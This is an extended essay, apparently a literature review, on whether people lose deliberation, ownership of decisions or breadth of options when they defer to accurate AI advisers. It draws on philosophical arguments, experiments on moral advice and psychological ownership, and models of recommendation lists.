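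This argument holds however accurate the adviser is. A perfectly reliable crossword solver spoils the crossword as much as a fairly reliable one, and knowing exactly how reliable it is doesn't prevent that. The argument applies only where people value the activity itself, though. It may cover planning a trip or choosing a present for a close friend, but few people enjoy comparing insurance plans. Even where it applies, losing a worthwhile activity needn't make someone less able to run their own life, particularly if they can stop using the solver whenever they want to do the puzzle themselves.

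### Enoch's case for taking the better answer

In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that concern for other people can require deference. Knutzen recounts Enoch's main example. Enoch, who is Israeli, has noticed that when a military conflict begins he tends to get swept up in the national mood, and weeks later he regrets what he thought. His colleague Alon is much quicker to reach the view that Enoch eventually adopts. When the next conflict begins and Enoch has to form an opinion, perhaps to vote, he thinks he should adopt Alon's.

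Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If someone else is more likely to be right, relying on one's own judgment increases that risk, so deferring to them is sometimes required and can even be admirable. He accepts that there is still something "fishy" about deferring, and attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgments. A good person cares about this particular victim's suffering, while someone who defers may care only about doing whatever turns out to be right.

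People who turn down accurate moral advice for the sake of their own development seem to face a powerful objection, because their mistakes may harm others. For example, a manager may have to choose which of 12 employees to lay off and have good evidence that an AI would choose more fairly. If the manager decides alone in order to become wiser, an employee may lose a job that they would have kept under a fairer choice.

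Knutzen replies to Enoch that if any risk of wrongdoing, however small, required deference, people would have to defer whenever they knew a better judge. Yet parents, he points out, needn't give up their children because somebody else would raise them better. He thinks people must take reasonable steps to avoid wronging others but may otherwise use their own judgment, even if they sometimes get things wrong. On his view, deference is clearly required only when a person must act, the stakes are substantial and someone else is better placed to decide. He expects most people to face such cases fairly rarely.

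That last expectation looks less safe if the adviser is an accurate AI. Most people don't have an Alon for every subject, and he would not always be free to talk. An AI could offer better judgment than their own on nearly every decision, so the size of the stakes would be the main limit on when people have to defer. Enoch and his critics could still compromise by having people act on the better answer and think the matter through afterwards. But a person who did this on every serious question would deliberate about those questions only after deciding them. Whether that is enough depends partly on when deciding for oneself is worth more than deciding correctly, which is the subject of Joseph Raz's independence condition.

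### Do these arguments apply to ordinary personal choices?

Most of what people ask an AI to decide isn't moral in the sense these philosophers mean. But Knutzen suspects the problem is wider than morality, and that it may also be a mistake to defer about whom to marry, whether to have chemotherapy or even how to spend a free afternoon. This hypothesis fits some of the arguments better than others.

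Enoch's argument for having to defer is much weaker for personal choices than for moral ones, because it rests on the danger to other people. Someone who picks the wrong hobby mostly harms themselves. It may be in their interest to take better advice, but adults can usually act imprudently without wronging anyone.

The abilities Hills describes are useful wherever similar decisions keep coming up. A patient who understands why a treatment suits them can tell when their circumstances have changed enough to ask again. But Hills argues that people should avoid deferring because of the role understanding plays in acting well and being good, and that argument doesn't obviously carry over to choosing a treatment. Some of Knutzen's reasons are also specific to morality. One is that societies correct their moral mistakes more easily if many people think independently. Another is that people ought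 to grasp the point of rules that bind everyone and that others will blame them for breaking. Neither reason has much bearing on how someone spends a free afternoon. He also thinks people should be able to justify their moral commitments to one another, and being able to justify a decision can matter for personal choices too.

Howell's argument also applies to decisions such as whether to move to another city. Someone who believes on an AI's word that they should move may find that they have no wish to go, and they would have to live there. In such cases it matters a great deal which values the advice is based on. Howell distinguishes advice that supplies new values from advice about what a person's existing values imply, as when a priest helps a parishioner balance honesty against respect for their parents. He finds the second kind less troubling because the conclusion is likely to fit the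 person's feelings, even if they couldn't have reached it alone. An AI that knows a user well and reasons from what they care about would give this second kind of advice.

Philosophers see the least to lose in deferring about plain facts, such as which plan will cost less. Most experiments on calibrated reliance use questions of this kind, because researchers need correct answers in order to score people.

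### Weighing the AI's answer instead of adopting it

Instead of deferring to an AI or deciding alone, a person might treat the AI's answer as one piece of evidence among others. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) defends a version of this, which he calls a total evidence view. He contrasts it with preemptionism, the view that a reliable authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons for and against a belief.

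Preemptionists argue that if an adviser has a better record than a person, any compromise between the two will pull the adviser's answers towards the person's mistakes. In the insurance example, the user lost 10 correct answers in every 100 by following the AI in only half of the disagreements. Lange replies that users may wrongly assume the AI has already considered what they know, may be unable to tell when it is wrong, and may give up their own reasons without getting any in return. The last happens when a doctor adopts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan produced it.

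According to Lange, users should give an AI's answer a lot of weight but add it to their other reasons. He turns this into a rule that users should defer unless the question is outside the area where the AI has proved itself, the AI shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or they have reasons of their own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

How much deliberation this leaves depends on how much the user's own evidence is worth. In the insurance example, the AI's 90% accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 and the user's 70% gives odds of 7 to 3. Because their errors are independent, weighing the two means multiplying the odds when they agree and dividing them when they disagree:

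agree: 9 × 7/3 = 21, or 21 to 1 (about 95%)

disagree: 9 ÷ 7/3 ≈ 3.9, or 3.9 to 1 (about 79%)

The user's own thinking moves their confidence in the AI's plan to 95% if they agree with it and 79% if they disagree. That difference would be useful if they could pay for a second opinion in doubtful cases, but without a second opinion they should pick the AI's plan whether or not they agree. Their own answer could change the choice only on questions where they were more than 90% reliable, such as when they knew about an operation planned for the spring. If the AI were right 99% of the time, their confidence would move only between about 97.7% and 99.6%.

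Even these figures hold only if the user's errors are independent of the AI's. If the user has typed in everything they know and the AI has made full use of it, their own verdict adds nothing, and they should be 90% confident in the AI's answer whether or not they agree with it. The total evidence view and preemptionism then lead to the same belief and the same choice.

Lange hopes that his rule will preserve people's skills, because they must stay alert to its exceptions. But three of the four exceptions concern the adviser, and a user could check for them without thinking about deductibles. The fourth, for overlooked reasons, does require thought about the plans, but Lange lets users deal with it by giving the AI the missing information and asking again, after which they would presumably defer. That leaves users mostly supervising the AI, which can be skilled work but isn't the same as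 weighing reasons for and against the options.

Lange argues that users should stay involved because it helps to catch mistakes. That gives them no reason to keep deliberating once deliberation stops improving the answers. This is not quite a failure by his own standards, since he is asking what it is rational to believe, and he doubts that many current systems qualify as authorities in his sense.

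Users who already know a lot will tend to be the ones who still have something to deliberate about. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) compare a nine-year-old and a professional editor who both use the writing tool Grammarly. They judge that the child's autonomy is minimal while the editor's remains high. They also think that users need calibrated trust to preserve their autonomy, but they count figuring things out for oneself as part of autonomy, along with trusting others for good reasons. A child who knew exactly how reliable Grammarly was could trust it for good reasons and might still figure out very little.

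### Do people weigh the reasons an AI gives them?

If the worry is that users get answers without reasons, the AI can supply the reasons too, but this helps only if users take them in. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this on British adults, using advice written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The dilemmas were everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

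In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some participants got selfish advice throughout and the others got generous advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but this made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced their answers.

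The second experiment, with 490 people, varied the quality of the adviser's earlier advice. Participants asked a system called "AdviceAI" two questions of their own and saw its advice on another dilemma. Half of them got sensible replies and the rest got useless ones. For example, it told one person who asked about lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Everyone then reconsidered a dilemma they had answered at the start, this time with advice from the first experiment.

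Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the good version about 71 points higher than the bad one on a 100-point scale after their two questions. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. The gap between people who got selfish advice and people who got generous advice widened from the first answer to the second by about 24 points with the good version and about 29 with the bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

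In the third experiment, with 663 people, the advice always favoured the selfish option. It came with good reasons, no reasons (only a neutral summary of the dilemma), or absurd ones, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Advice with absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the generous option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

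The finding about reasons is striking but not decisive. Judging by the averages, participants who got good reasons moved by roughly 10 points, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect of reasons. A bare recommendation may also prompt people to think. Anyone told to sell the laptop online can see that the reason is the extra $100, especially when the same message repeats both prices. Some participants whom the researchers count as deferring may therefore have reconsidered the dilemma for themselves.

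These results are only indirect evidence about accurate advice, because nobody established which answers were right. Selfish and generous advice about the same laptop both had an effect, and they can't both have been correct. The participants also weren't calibrated, because they gave no less weight to an adviser that had just recommended interpretive dance, even though they rated it as much less trustworthy. In Lee and See's terms, their trust followed the system's performance but their reliance did not. So the experiments can't show what happens to people who defer only when they should. They do suggest that adding good reasons to an answer won't by itself get people to weigh those reasons, and an assistant that asked questions instead might do better.

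There is some evidence that people want more from an adviser than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option. When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

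Park and colleagues suggest that people may go to advisers to consider alternatives, which would mean they wanted help deliberating and not just a verdict. But participants may simply have chosen an adviser who agreed with them. The researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire, and people's actual opinions about a dilemma may differ from that inference. If the two matched 60% of the time, the only adviser recommending against the inferred option would get 40% of the choices and the other two about 30% each, which is very close to the result.

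Participants also became more reluctant as the AI's role grew. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time when the task was to consult one about a situation, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them in the same situation. Many may have wanted to keep the decision for themselves. But they had not seen the advisers handle these new tasks, so they may only have doubted that they would do them well.

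## Can a person still own a decision that an AI got right for them?

People who let an adviser deliberate for them may still have to explain the decision to someone else. Suppose a school in another town offers a teacher a job as head of department. She gives an AI assistant her household budget, her partner's working hours and notes on what she wants from the next few years, and it advises her to decline. The advice is sound, and the assistant has been right about similar questions often enough to justify following it. She declines, and her family asks her why.

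She caused the decision, since the school would have hired her if she hadn't turned it down. Her family can also hold her responsible for it. If her partner was hoping to move, "the assistant told me to" won't excuse her. But if all she can say is that the assistant recommended it and is usually right, she can't justify the decision with reasons of her own.

Her reply gives her family good reason to believe that she chose correctly, but they still don't know what was wrong with the job. If the problem was the pay, the school might improve its offer, and if it was the drive, her partner might change his hours. They can't discuss this with her because she doesn't know which of these mattered.

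She could ask the assistant for its reasons and repeat them. That would help her family, but the reasons would be hers only if she accepted them as grounds for declining. One test is to ask her what would have led her to take the job. If she can honestly answer only "a different recommendation", she doesn't fully own the decision.

### Causing an outcome and taking the blame for it

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) tested whether people feel that they caused something when a computer carries out their instruction. In the second of its two experiments (47 people in the analysis), participants pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to gain or lose 10 points. In some rounds participants picked the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar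 and the computer picked at random.

The researchers asked participants to estimate the time between events, because people tend to perceive an action and its result as closer together when they feel they caused the result. Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, after an adjustment for its true length. They didn't underestimate the gap between the voice and the movement, even when they had picked the direction. But when the researchers asked them outright, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had picked its direction, and mostly said they hadn't if the computer had picked it.

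Pressing the space bar is a little like telling an AI agent to choose a plan and sign up for it. The teacher's case is closer to pressing the arrow key, since she turned down the job herself. The computer in this experiment chose at random, so the result is only indirectly relevant to an AI that chooses well. Didion and colleagues also describe a more relevant earlier experiment, in which a lot of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals.

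An AI adviser seems to take no more of the blame for a decision than a human adviser does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and the adviser whose recommendation the decision-maker had followed, with higher scores assigning more of it to the adviser. Human advisers scored 37.5 on average and AI advisers 35.0 when the advice was generous, compared with 37.8 and 35.7 when it was selfish. The differences are small, but they suggest that someone who follows an AI keeps slightly more of the responsibility than someone who follows a person.

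### Can a calibrated user stop feeling entitled to decide?

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deferring to automated systems can erode people's sense of being legitimate decision-makers. They focus on what they call strong automation bias, following a recommendation despite having seen evidence against it, and blame it on overtrust. They accept that deference may be rational, and that human intervention might even be undesirable, when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that people can't check. Their arguments are therefore aimed at people who overtrust a system, and only some also apply to calibrated users.

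The argument from inconsistency that Jovchevski and colleagues make doesn't apply to calibrated users. They imagine a radiologist whose system labels a lung nodule benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has a long history of smoking, judges that it probably isn't benign, and discharges the patient anyway, which conflicts with the radiologist's own belief. But when a calibrated user in the earlier insurance example learns that the AI disagrees with them, they conclude that there is about a 79% chance the AI's plan is cheaper. Choosing that plan fits what they now believe. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the argument doesn't cover people who trust the system more than their own assessment. They add that someone who keeps deferring as the system's errors accumulate may have lost the capacity to revise their beliefs, but such a person wouldn't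 be calibrated either.

Their argument about standing is harder to dismiss. On some accounts, people act autonomously only if they see themselves as having the authority to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues think several features of workplaces weaken this attitude. People see automated outputs as objective. Employers may demand a long justification from staff who depart from a recommendation, which discourages disagreement. Staff who get less practice become less confident in their own judgment. Finally, people rely more on a system that really does outperform them, which gives its outputs still more authority. None of these requires anyone to overestimate the system, and the last is strongest when the system is accurate.

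Whether a calibrated user loses anything this way depends on which kind of authority they give up. A person may have authority because they are likely to be right, or because the decision is theirs to make. Someone who is right 70% of the time about insurance costs should defer on those costs to an AI that is right 90% of the time, but the decision is still theirs. The teacher can believe that the assistant predicts her finances better than she does and still regard the job as hers to accept or refuse. She would lose something important if she went from thinking "it knows better than I do" to thinking "it isn't really up to me". This could happen even if she estimated the assistant's accuracy perfectly, so measuring her calibration would not reveal it.

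It's unclear how often this happens. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which 84 students judged the same reasoning more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a person. This is evidence of how people see machines, but it doesn't tell us how they see themselves.

Jovchevski and colleagues also make an argument about answerability, which comes closest to the teacher's difficulty. They hold that people who make high-stakes decisions about others must be able to justify them with first-order reasons, which are reasons about the case itself, such as the shape of the nodule. Someone who defers offers a second-order reason instead, that the system is reliable. They think this isn't enough on its own when basic human interests are at issue, because we keep a person involved so that someone will treat the recommendation as open to challenge.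 In their view, people can follow the system and still keep "deliberative ownership", provided they reflect critically on what they are endorsing.

This argument seems to apply to correct deference as much as to mistaken deference. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour cells with AI help. In 67 cases the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias. But the experts presumably couldn't tell the two groups apart when they switched, and could have given the same explanation for both. If saying "the system is usually right" isn't enough to answer for the 38, it isn't enough for the 29 either. The AI was a poor guide in these cases, so they aren't evidence about accurate AI, but the same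 reasoning would apply if it had been right in 66 of the 67.

Still, the second-order reason is sometimes enough. A user who says "I wanted the cheaper plan, and the AI predicts costs better than I do" has given a complete answer, because they cared only about cost. The teacher's answer is incomplete because she might have declined the job for several reasons, each reflecting something different about what she wants.

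### When other people prefer the AI's judgment

Ownership also depends on whether other people treat someone's judgment as worth having. *When Trust is Zero Sum* (Malone, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) describes trust as a rivalrous good, meaning that giving it to one party can leave less for another. If a doctor and a computer program recommend incompatible treatments, the patient can follow only one. Malone and colleagues grant that trust isn't always rivalrous, since people can sometimes combine conflicting advice or hedge.

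They are mainly concerned about workers who keep their jobs when AI arrives but must consult it, defer to it or agree with it before they act. They call this an epistemic harm, a term taken from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, because it fails to recognise a competent person as an expert. They argue that much of the meaning people find in work comes from making decisions, answering for them and taking credit when they go well.

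A small difference in accuracy can remove nearly all of a person's influence. Suppose an insurance broker picks the cheaper of two plans 85% of the time, an AI picks it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A client who can't tell which of them is right when they disagree should always follow the AI. The broker is still a good judge of plans but no longer changes any of the client's choices, and the same would be true of a broker who was right 89% of the time.

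The client probably doesn't wrong the broker by doing this. Malone and colleagues say that workers in this position don't get the trust they're entitled to, but surely nobody is entitled to have clients choose worse plans. Their claim is more plausible when people trust a competent woman less than an equally competent man, but in that case the trust is miscalibrated. Either way, the broker loses some agency, because they can no longer act effectively on their professional judgment.

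Malone and colleagues accept that this loss is sometimes worth it. They think getting the right answer about whether a tumour is cancerous may matter more than the doctor's standing. They contrast this with a radio DJ choosing songs to get listeners dancing. Even if an AI would always choose better songs, they argue, a slightly worse playlist matters too little to justify taking the choice away from the DJ. Because everyone in this example knows that the AI is better, any harm to the DJ can't be due to misplaced trust. But Malone and colleagues don't present any data on whether workers experience losing such choices as a harm.

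The teacher is better protected than the broker. Her family might rightly trust the assistant's predictions over hers, and might even start asking it directly, but her say over her own career never depended on making the best predictions about it.

### Do some decisions need a human owner even when the AI is right?

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a person must own some decisions, such as sending someone to prison for life or refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment, even if an AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. A judge owes a defendant recognition respect, which is the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. To show it, someone must endorse the decision as their own while appreciating what it means for this particular person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who merely reports an AI's output doesn't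 bear this weight, and she argues that an AI can't, because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share human vulnerability.

A person can be held responsible for a decision without ever having owned it. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a report for the Council of Europe, that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they only partly controlled.

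Susienka goes too far in claiming that people deserve a judgment about their own case, instead of a report about people like them, because probability tells us nothing about an individual case. If that were true, nobody could use survival rates to choose a treatment. Her main argument doesn't need this claim, since a judge could take the odds seriously and still bear responsibility for the sentence.

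Much of the argument concerns what decision-makers owe to the people they decide about, so it doesn't directly apply to someone deciding for themselves. The teacher is deciding for herself, but her decision also affects her partner and children, who may want to know that she thought about them. Even a recommendation that took their interests into account perfectly wouldn't show that she had thought about them.

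Susienka also argues that outsourcing decisions degrades the people who do it. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she says that people thrive partly by taking responsibility for their societies, and that those who come to think they have nothing to contribute treat themselves with less respect than their dignity demands. She expects this to happen gradually as outsourcing becomes normal, and like Jovchevski and colleagues, she doesn't measure it. She is writing about citizens, but a person who handed every personal decision to an assistant could come to see themselves the same way.

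Her idea of endorsement applies best here. It is a weaker requirement than the one Jovchevski and colleagues set, since a person can endorse a conclusion without having worked it out. The teacher could read the recommendation, think about what it means (five more years at the same school, no promotion, her mother nearby) and commit herself to it. She would then recognise the decision as her own, even if she still couldn't say why declining was better than accepting. Thinking it over in this way might also improve the decision. Susienka suggests that judges who have to apply the law themselves keep asking whether the law is right, and the teacher might similarly notice that what she told the assistant about her priorities is out of date.

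### Do people feel that good AI-assisted work is theirs?

Most experiments measure psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), this feeling can develop through controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. A person can feel this way about a decision without being able to answer for it, so these experiments cover only part of ownership.

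People often claim authorship of text they don't feel is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards from New York, one written alone and three with GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI-assisted card, chose another from three AI versions, and had no say in the third. They then rated whether each text should belong to them or to the AI. Compared with the card they wrote alone, they rated all three AI-assisted cards as belonging more to the AI, with no detectable difference among the three. Yet for each AI-assisted card, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author when they posted it online.

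In a second experiment, 96 people received one postcard supposedly written by an AI and one supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. They felt more ownership of the AI's text than of Sasha's, and credited the AI slightly less often (71 times, compared with 79 for Sasha). Draxler and colleagues suggest that people see AI more as a tool than as a co-author. People credited the AI much more often than in the first experiment, but this may be because the form listed it as an option. These findings don't show what happens when an AI gets a decision right, because writing a postcard has no right answer.

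Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) come closer in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* because they could score the quality of the work. They gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. One group had only the case documents. The other groups also had either a chatbot, an analysis the AI had completed in advance, or an empty framework that the AI filled in as they talked to it. Participants then answered questions about the case, and the researchers scored how many important points the answers covered.

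AI help raised coverage by 3.65 percentage points on average. It also lowered psychological ownership by 0.42 standard deviations, as measured by questions about whether the preparation felt like the participant's own work, reflected their own reasoning and was something they felt responsible for. But participants in all four groups felt about equally in control of the process, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7. Participants who directed the AI step by step didn't report detectably more ownership than those who received the completed analysis.

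This is the best evidence so far that people can get useful help, stay in control and still feel that the result is less their own. But Ma and colleagues didn't measure whether participants relied on the AI to the right degree. Also, only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered the study are in the analysis, and the proportion who finished differed between the groups, which could have distorted the comparison.

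The most relevant experiment for personal matters is *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), which had 470 participants and compared goals that people wrote for themselves with goals that a language model wrote for them. The model's goals scored higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. But people who wrote their own goals felt more ownership and commitment, and two weeks later they had done far more to achieve them. Differences in ownership statistically accounted for all of the difference in motivation and part of the difference in follow-through. The experiment varied who wrote the goals, not how people felt about them, so it can't prove that feeling more ownership caused these differences.

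The experiment is stronger evidence that ownership affects whether people act than that accurate advice harms them. The model's goals scored better on a checklist that left out follow-through, but a well-worded goal that someone ignores isn't a good goal for them. If follow-through had counted, the model might well have scored lower, and a calibrated user would have written their own goals.

People can also feel more ownership of a decision than is warranted. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts. Some may have contributed more ideas. But the teacher could type three pages about the job offer, feel involved, and still not know why she should decline it.

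### How patients and leaders own decisions made on advice

An obvious reply is that people have always owned decisions they made on expert advice. Patients follow advice from surgeons, and mayors follow advice from engineers, usually without being able to check it. If the teacher doesn't own her decision, then patients and mayors don't seem to own theirs either.

A surgeon tells a patient with a bad knee that an operation offers a better chance of walking without pain than more physiotherapy, but that recovery will take six weeks. The patient defers completely to the surgeon about the odds, but decides based on their own priorities. Asked why they agreed to the operation, they can say that they would rather spend six weeks on the sofa than keep missing walks with their grandchildren. They can also say what would have changed their mind, such as a recovery that took a year.

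Similarly, a mayor who closes a bridge on an engineer's advice can say that she won't accept a 1% risk of collapse to save drivers 20 minutes. She asks what would make the bridge safe, decides whether to pay for a ferry and takes questions from angry commuters. A mayor who signed whatever the engineers put on her desk would still be responsible for the closure, but the engineers would in effect be running the roads. So the reply shows only that people can own decisions made on advice.

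Leaders don't seem to need a special feeling of control to own a decision. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment in which one person's key press prompted another to act. The timing measure gave no sign that either felt they had caused the final outcome. A mayor's ownership of the closure has to come from what she can say and do about it.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, found a similar pattern among people using AI. They asked people to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that didn't. Respondents didn't feel that work was their own when they had merely approved it. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another didn't understand much of the code an AI had produced for them and didn't feel responsible for it. But people could feel ownership of work they couldn't have done themselves.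 Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they didn't own. One respondent compared the work to directing a human paralegal.

The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks and social media. Respondents also chose which tasks to describe, and may have felt ownership of some because they cared about them from the start. That might explain why Wei and colleagues found that leading the work mattered, whereas Ma and colleagues found no detectable benefit from directing the AI. Ma's participants, by contrast, were preparing for someone else's negotiation on behalf of a fictitious organisation.

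The teacher could do what the patient does. She could tell her family, "The assistant worked out that we'd have $300 a month less after rent, and I don't want money to be that tight while the children are small." She would still rely on the assistant for the figure as much as before, and she would still decline the job. She could even work out this reason after reading the recommendation, as long as she would have rejected a recommendation that didn't fit what she wanted. So her reliance can be well calibrated and the decision can still be her own. But calibration doesn't guarantee this, because she would be just as well calibrated if she could only say that the assistant had told her to decline.

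Her position is more difficult if the assistant also predicts her priorities better than she does. Suppose it tells her that she would mind the tight budget more than she would enjoy the promotion. If she thinks about it and recognises that this is true of her, the reason becomes hers, much as it would if an old friend had pointed it out. If she doesn't, but goes along with it because the assistant is usually right about her, she can tell her family no more than she could before.

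## Can good recommendations narrow the options a person considers?

The teacher who turned down the job considered only accepting or declining it, because those were the options she had asked her assistant about. Declining may well have been the better of the two. But the school might have agreed to a four-day week, or she might have found a similar post nearer home. If neither she nor the assistant thought of these possibilities, she chose from fewer options than she had, even though the advice was good and the decision may have been fully her own.

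Consumer researchers call the options a person weighs, out of all those available, the consideration set. Calibration concerns whether to accept or reject what the AI offers, so it doesn't cover this set. Under the decision-theoretic definition described earlier, only disagreements between the person and the AI matter, so missing a better option that neither came up with doesn't count as a loss.

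### Twenty flats and a list of three

Suppose someone is moving to a new city where 20 flats are available within their budget. They tell an AI assistant that they want low rent, a short commute and a quiet street, and how much each matters. The assistant lists three flats. Its lists include the best flat by the user's stated criteria 90% of the time, and the user knows this from its record. They view all three, pick the best of them and sign the lease.

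It would rarely make sense for them to look further. The 17 unlisted flats share the remaining 10%, so each has about a 0.6% chance of being the best. Suppose that when the best flat is unlisted, it is worth $40 a month more to them than the best listed one. Checking all 17 would then gain them $4 a month on average, or $48 over a year's lease, and would take eight and a half hours at half an hour per flat. Most people could reasonably stop at three, so this user relies on the list as much as they should, yet never considers 17 of the 20 options.

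*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how long a list of recommendations should be. The user benefits from the item they choose, but describing their preferences and looking through the list both take effort. The ideal list is long enough to include something they would like very much and short enough to limit the searching. This is a sensible way to design a list, but the model doesn't count any benefit from considering an option and rejecting it. If narrowing a person's options is a loss in itself, a designer who followed the model perfectly could still cause that loss.

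Whether the assistant has shrunk the user's consideration set depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who would have viewed all 20 flats now considers only three. But a newcomer to the city might have thought of only two, perhaps because a colleague mentioned them. If those two were effectively random picks, they would include the best flat only 10% of the time. The assistant gives the newcomer one more flat to consider and raises that chance to 90%. Picking at random, the newcomer would have to consider 18 flats to have the same chance.

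Shoppers seem to fall between these two cases. In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, an experiment from 2000, some participants shopped in a simulated online store with a tool that recommended products. They searched less and considered fewer products than those without the tool, but the products they considered were better, and so were their purchases. The groups therefore differed in accuracy as well as in the number of products they considered. To say whether the shoppers with the tool lost anything, we need some account of what the products they didn't consider were worth.

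### When is a smaller set of options a loss?

Economists have tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives someone. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that three reasonable-looking assumptions lead to a very simple measure:

- Any two sets with a single option give equal freedom, since neither allows a choice.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

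The first assumption implies that flat A alone gives as much freedom as flat B alone. The third implies that adding flat C to both leaves them equal, so A and C together give as much freedom as B and C. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size give equal freedom, and the second assumption implies that larger sets give more freedom than smaller ones. Two sets can therefore be compared by counting their options.

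Under a strict reading of the counting rule, the assistant has taken nothing away, because all 20 flats are still on the market. The rule detects narrowing only if we count the options a person weighs instead of the options open to them. That seems a fair extension, since nobody can choose a flat they have never heard of. By this count, the list leaves the person who would have viewed everything with 17 fewer options, and the newcomer with one more.

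Counting options has obvious problems, though, one of which Pattanaik and Xu pointed out themselves. Someone who can travel by train or by car seems to have more choice than someone who can travel in a blue car or an otherwise identical red one, but counting treats them as equal. Similarly, three nearly identical flats in one building offer less choice than three flats in different parts of the city.

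The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that the value of the options matters as well. Three options that a person thinks are terrible surely give them less freedom than three they think are excellent. By this standard, three flats that suit the user may give them more freedom than ten that don't, and the shoppers in the online store may have gained freedom even though they considered fewer products.

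Sen also rejected the idea that only the best option matters, which would make a list of one as good as a list of three. Someone who fasts eats as little as someone who is starving, but the person who fasts could have eaten. Similarly, someone who takes a flat after turning down two others has made a choice that someone with only that flat to consider has not, even though both end up in the same flat.

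Considering fewer options seems to be a loss when a person would otherwise have weighed the missing options and had reason to value them, even if they would have made the same choice. This makes the loss quite rare for people who would have considered very little on their own, but more serious for people who know a subject well or enjoy exploring it.

### How options drop out of view

An AI can narrow someone's options most directly by giving a single recommendation, because the person then compares one option with doing nothing. But a shortlist isn't always better, as Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) show with a mathematical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*. Shoppers in the model pay too much attention to whichever of price or quality stands out more between two products. An assistant always lists the two best products for the shopper and ranks them accurately, yet some shoppers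 end up worse off.

For example, suppose a shop sells laptop A for $600 and laptop C for $300, and a shopper values A at $1,000 and C at $400. A costs twice as much as C but is worth two and a half times as much, so quality stands out. The shopper buys A and is $400 better off. Now suppose an assistant finds laptop B, which the shopper values at $780, at another shop for $400, and competition pushes the price of A down to $550. The assistant lists A and B. A costs 38% more than B but is worth only 28% more, so price stands out. If this leads the shopper to count only 60% of each laptop's value, B looks like the better deal. The shopper buys B and is $380 better off, $20 less than before, even though A was on the list and had become cheaper.

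This shopper would have avoided the mistake if an agent had bought the laptop that was best for them, or if they had known that the assistant ranked A first and followed the ranking, which is what calibrated reliance would mean here. Weighing more options is therefore not always good for people, even when it preserves some of their freedom. Guo, Xu and Zhang derived this result from assumptions and didn't test it on anyone. They also find that shoppers as a group can gain even when some of them lose in this way.

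AI agents may consider only a few of the available options. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped for simulated customers, and most of the models contacted only a few businesses even when the researchers showed them more. Several models also made worse purchases when given longer lists. These were 2025 models that often chose badly, so the result is only indirect evidence about accurate agents. But it suggests that a user who delegates a search shouldn't assume the agent has looked at every option.

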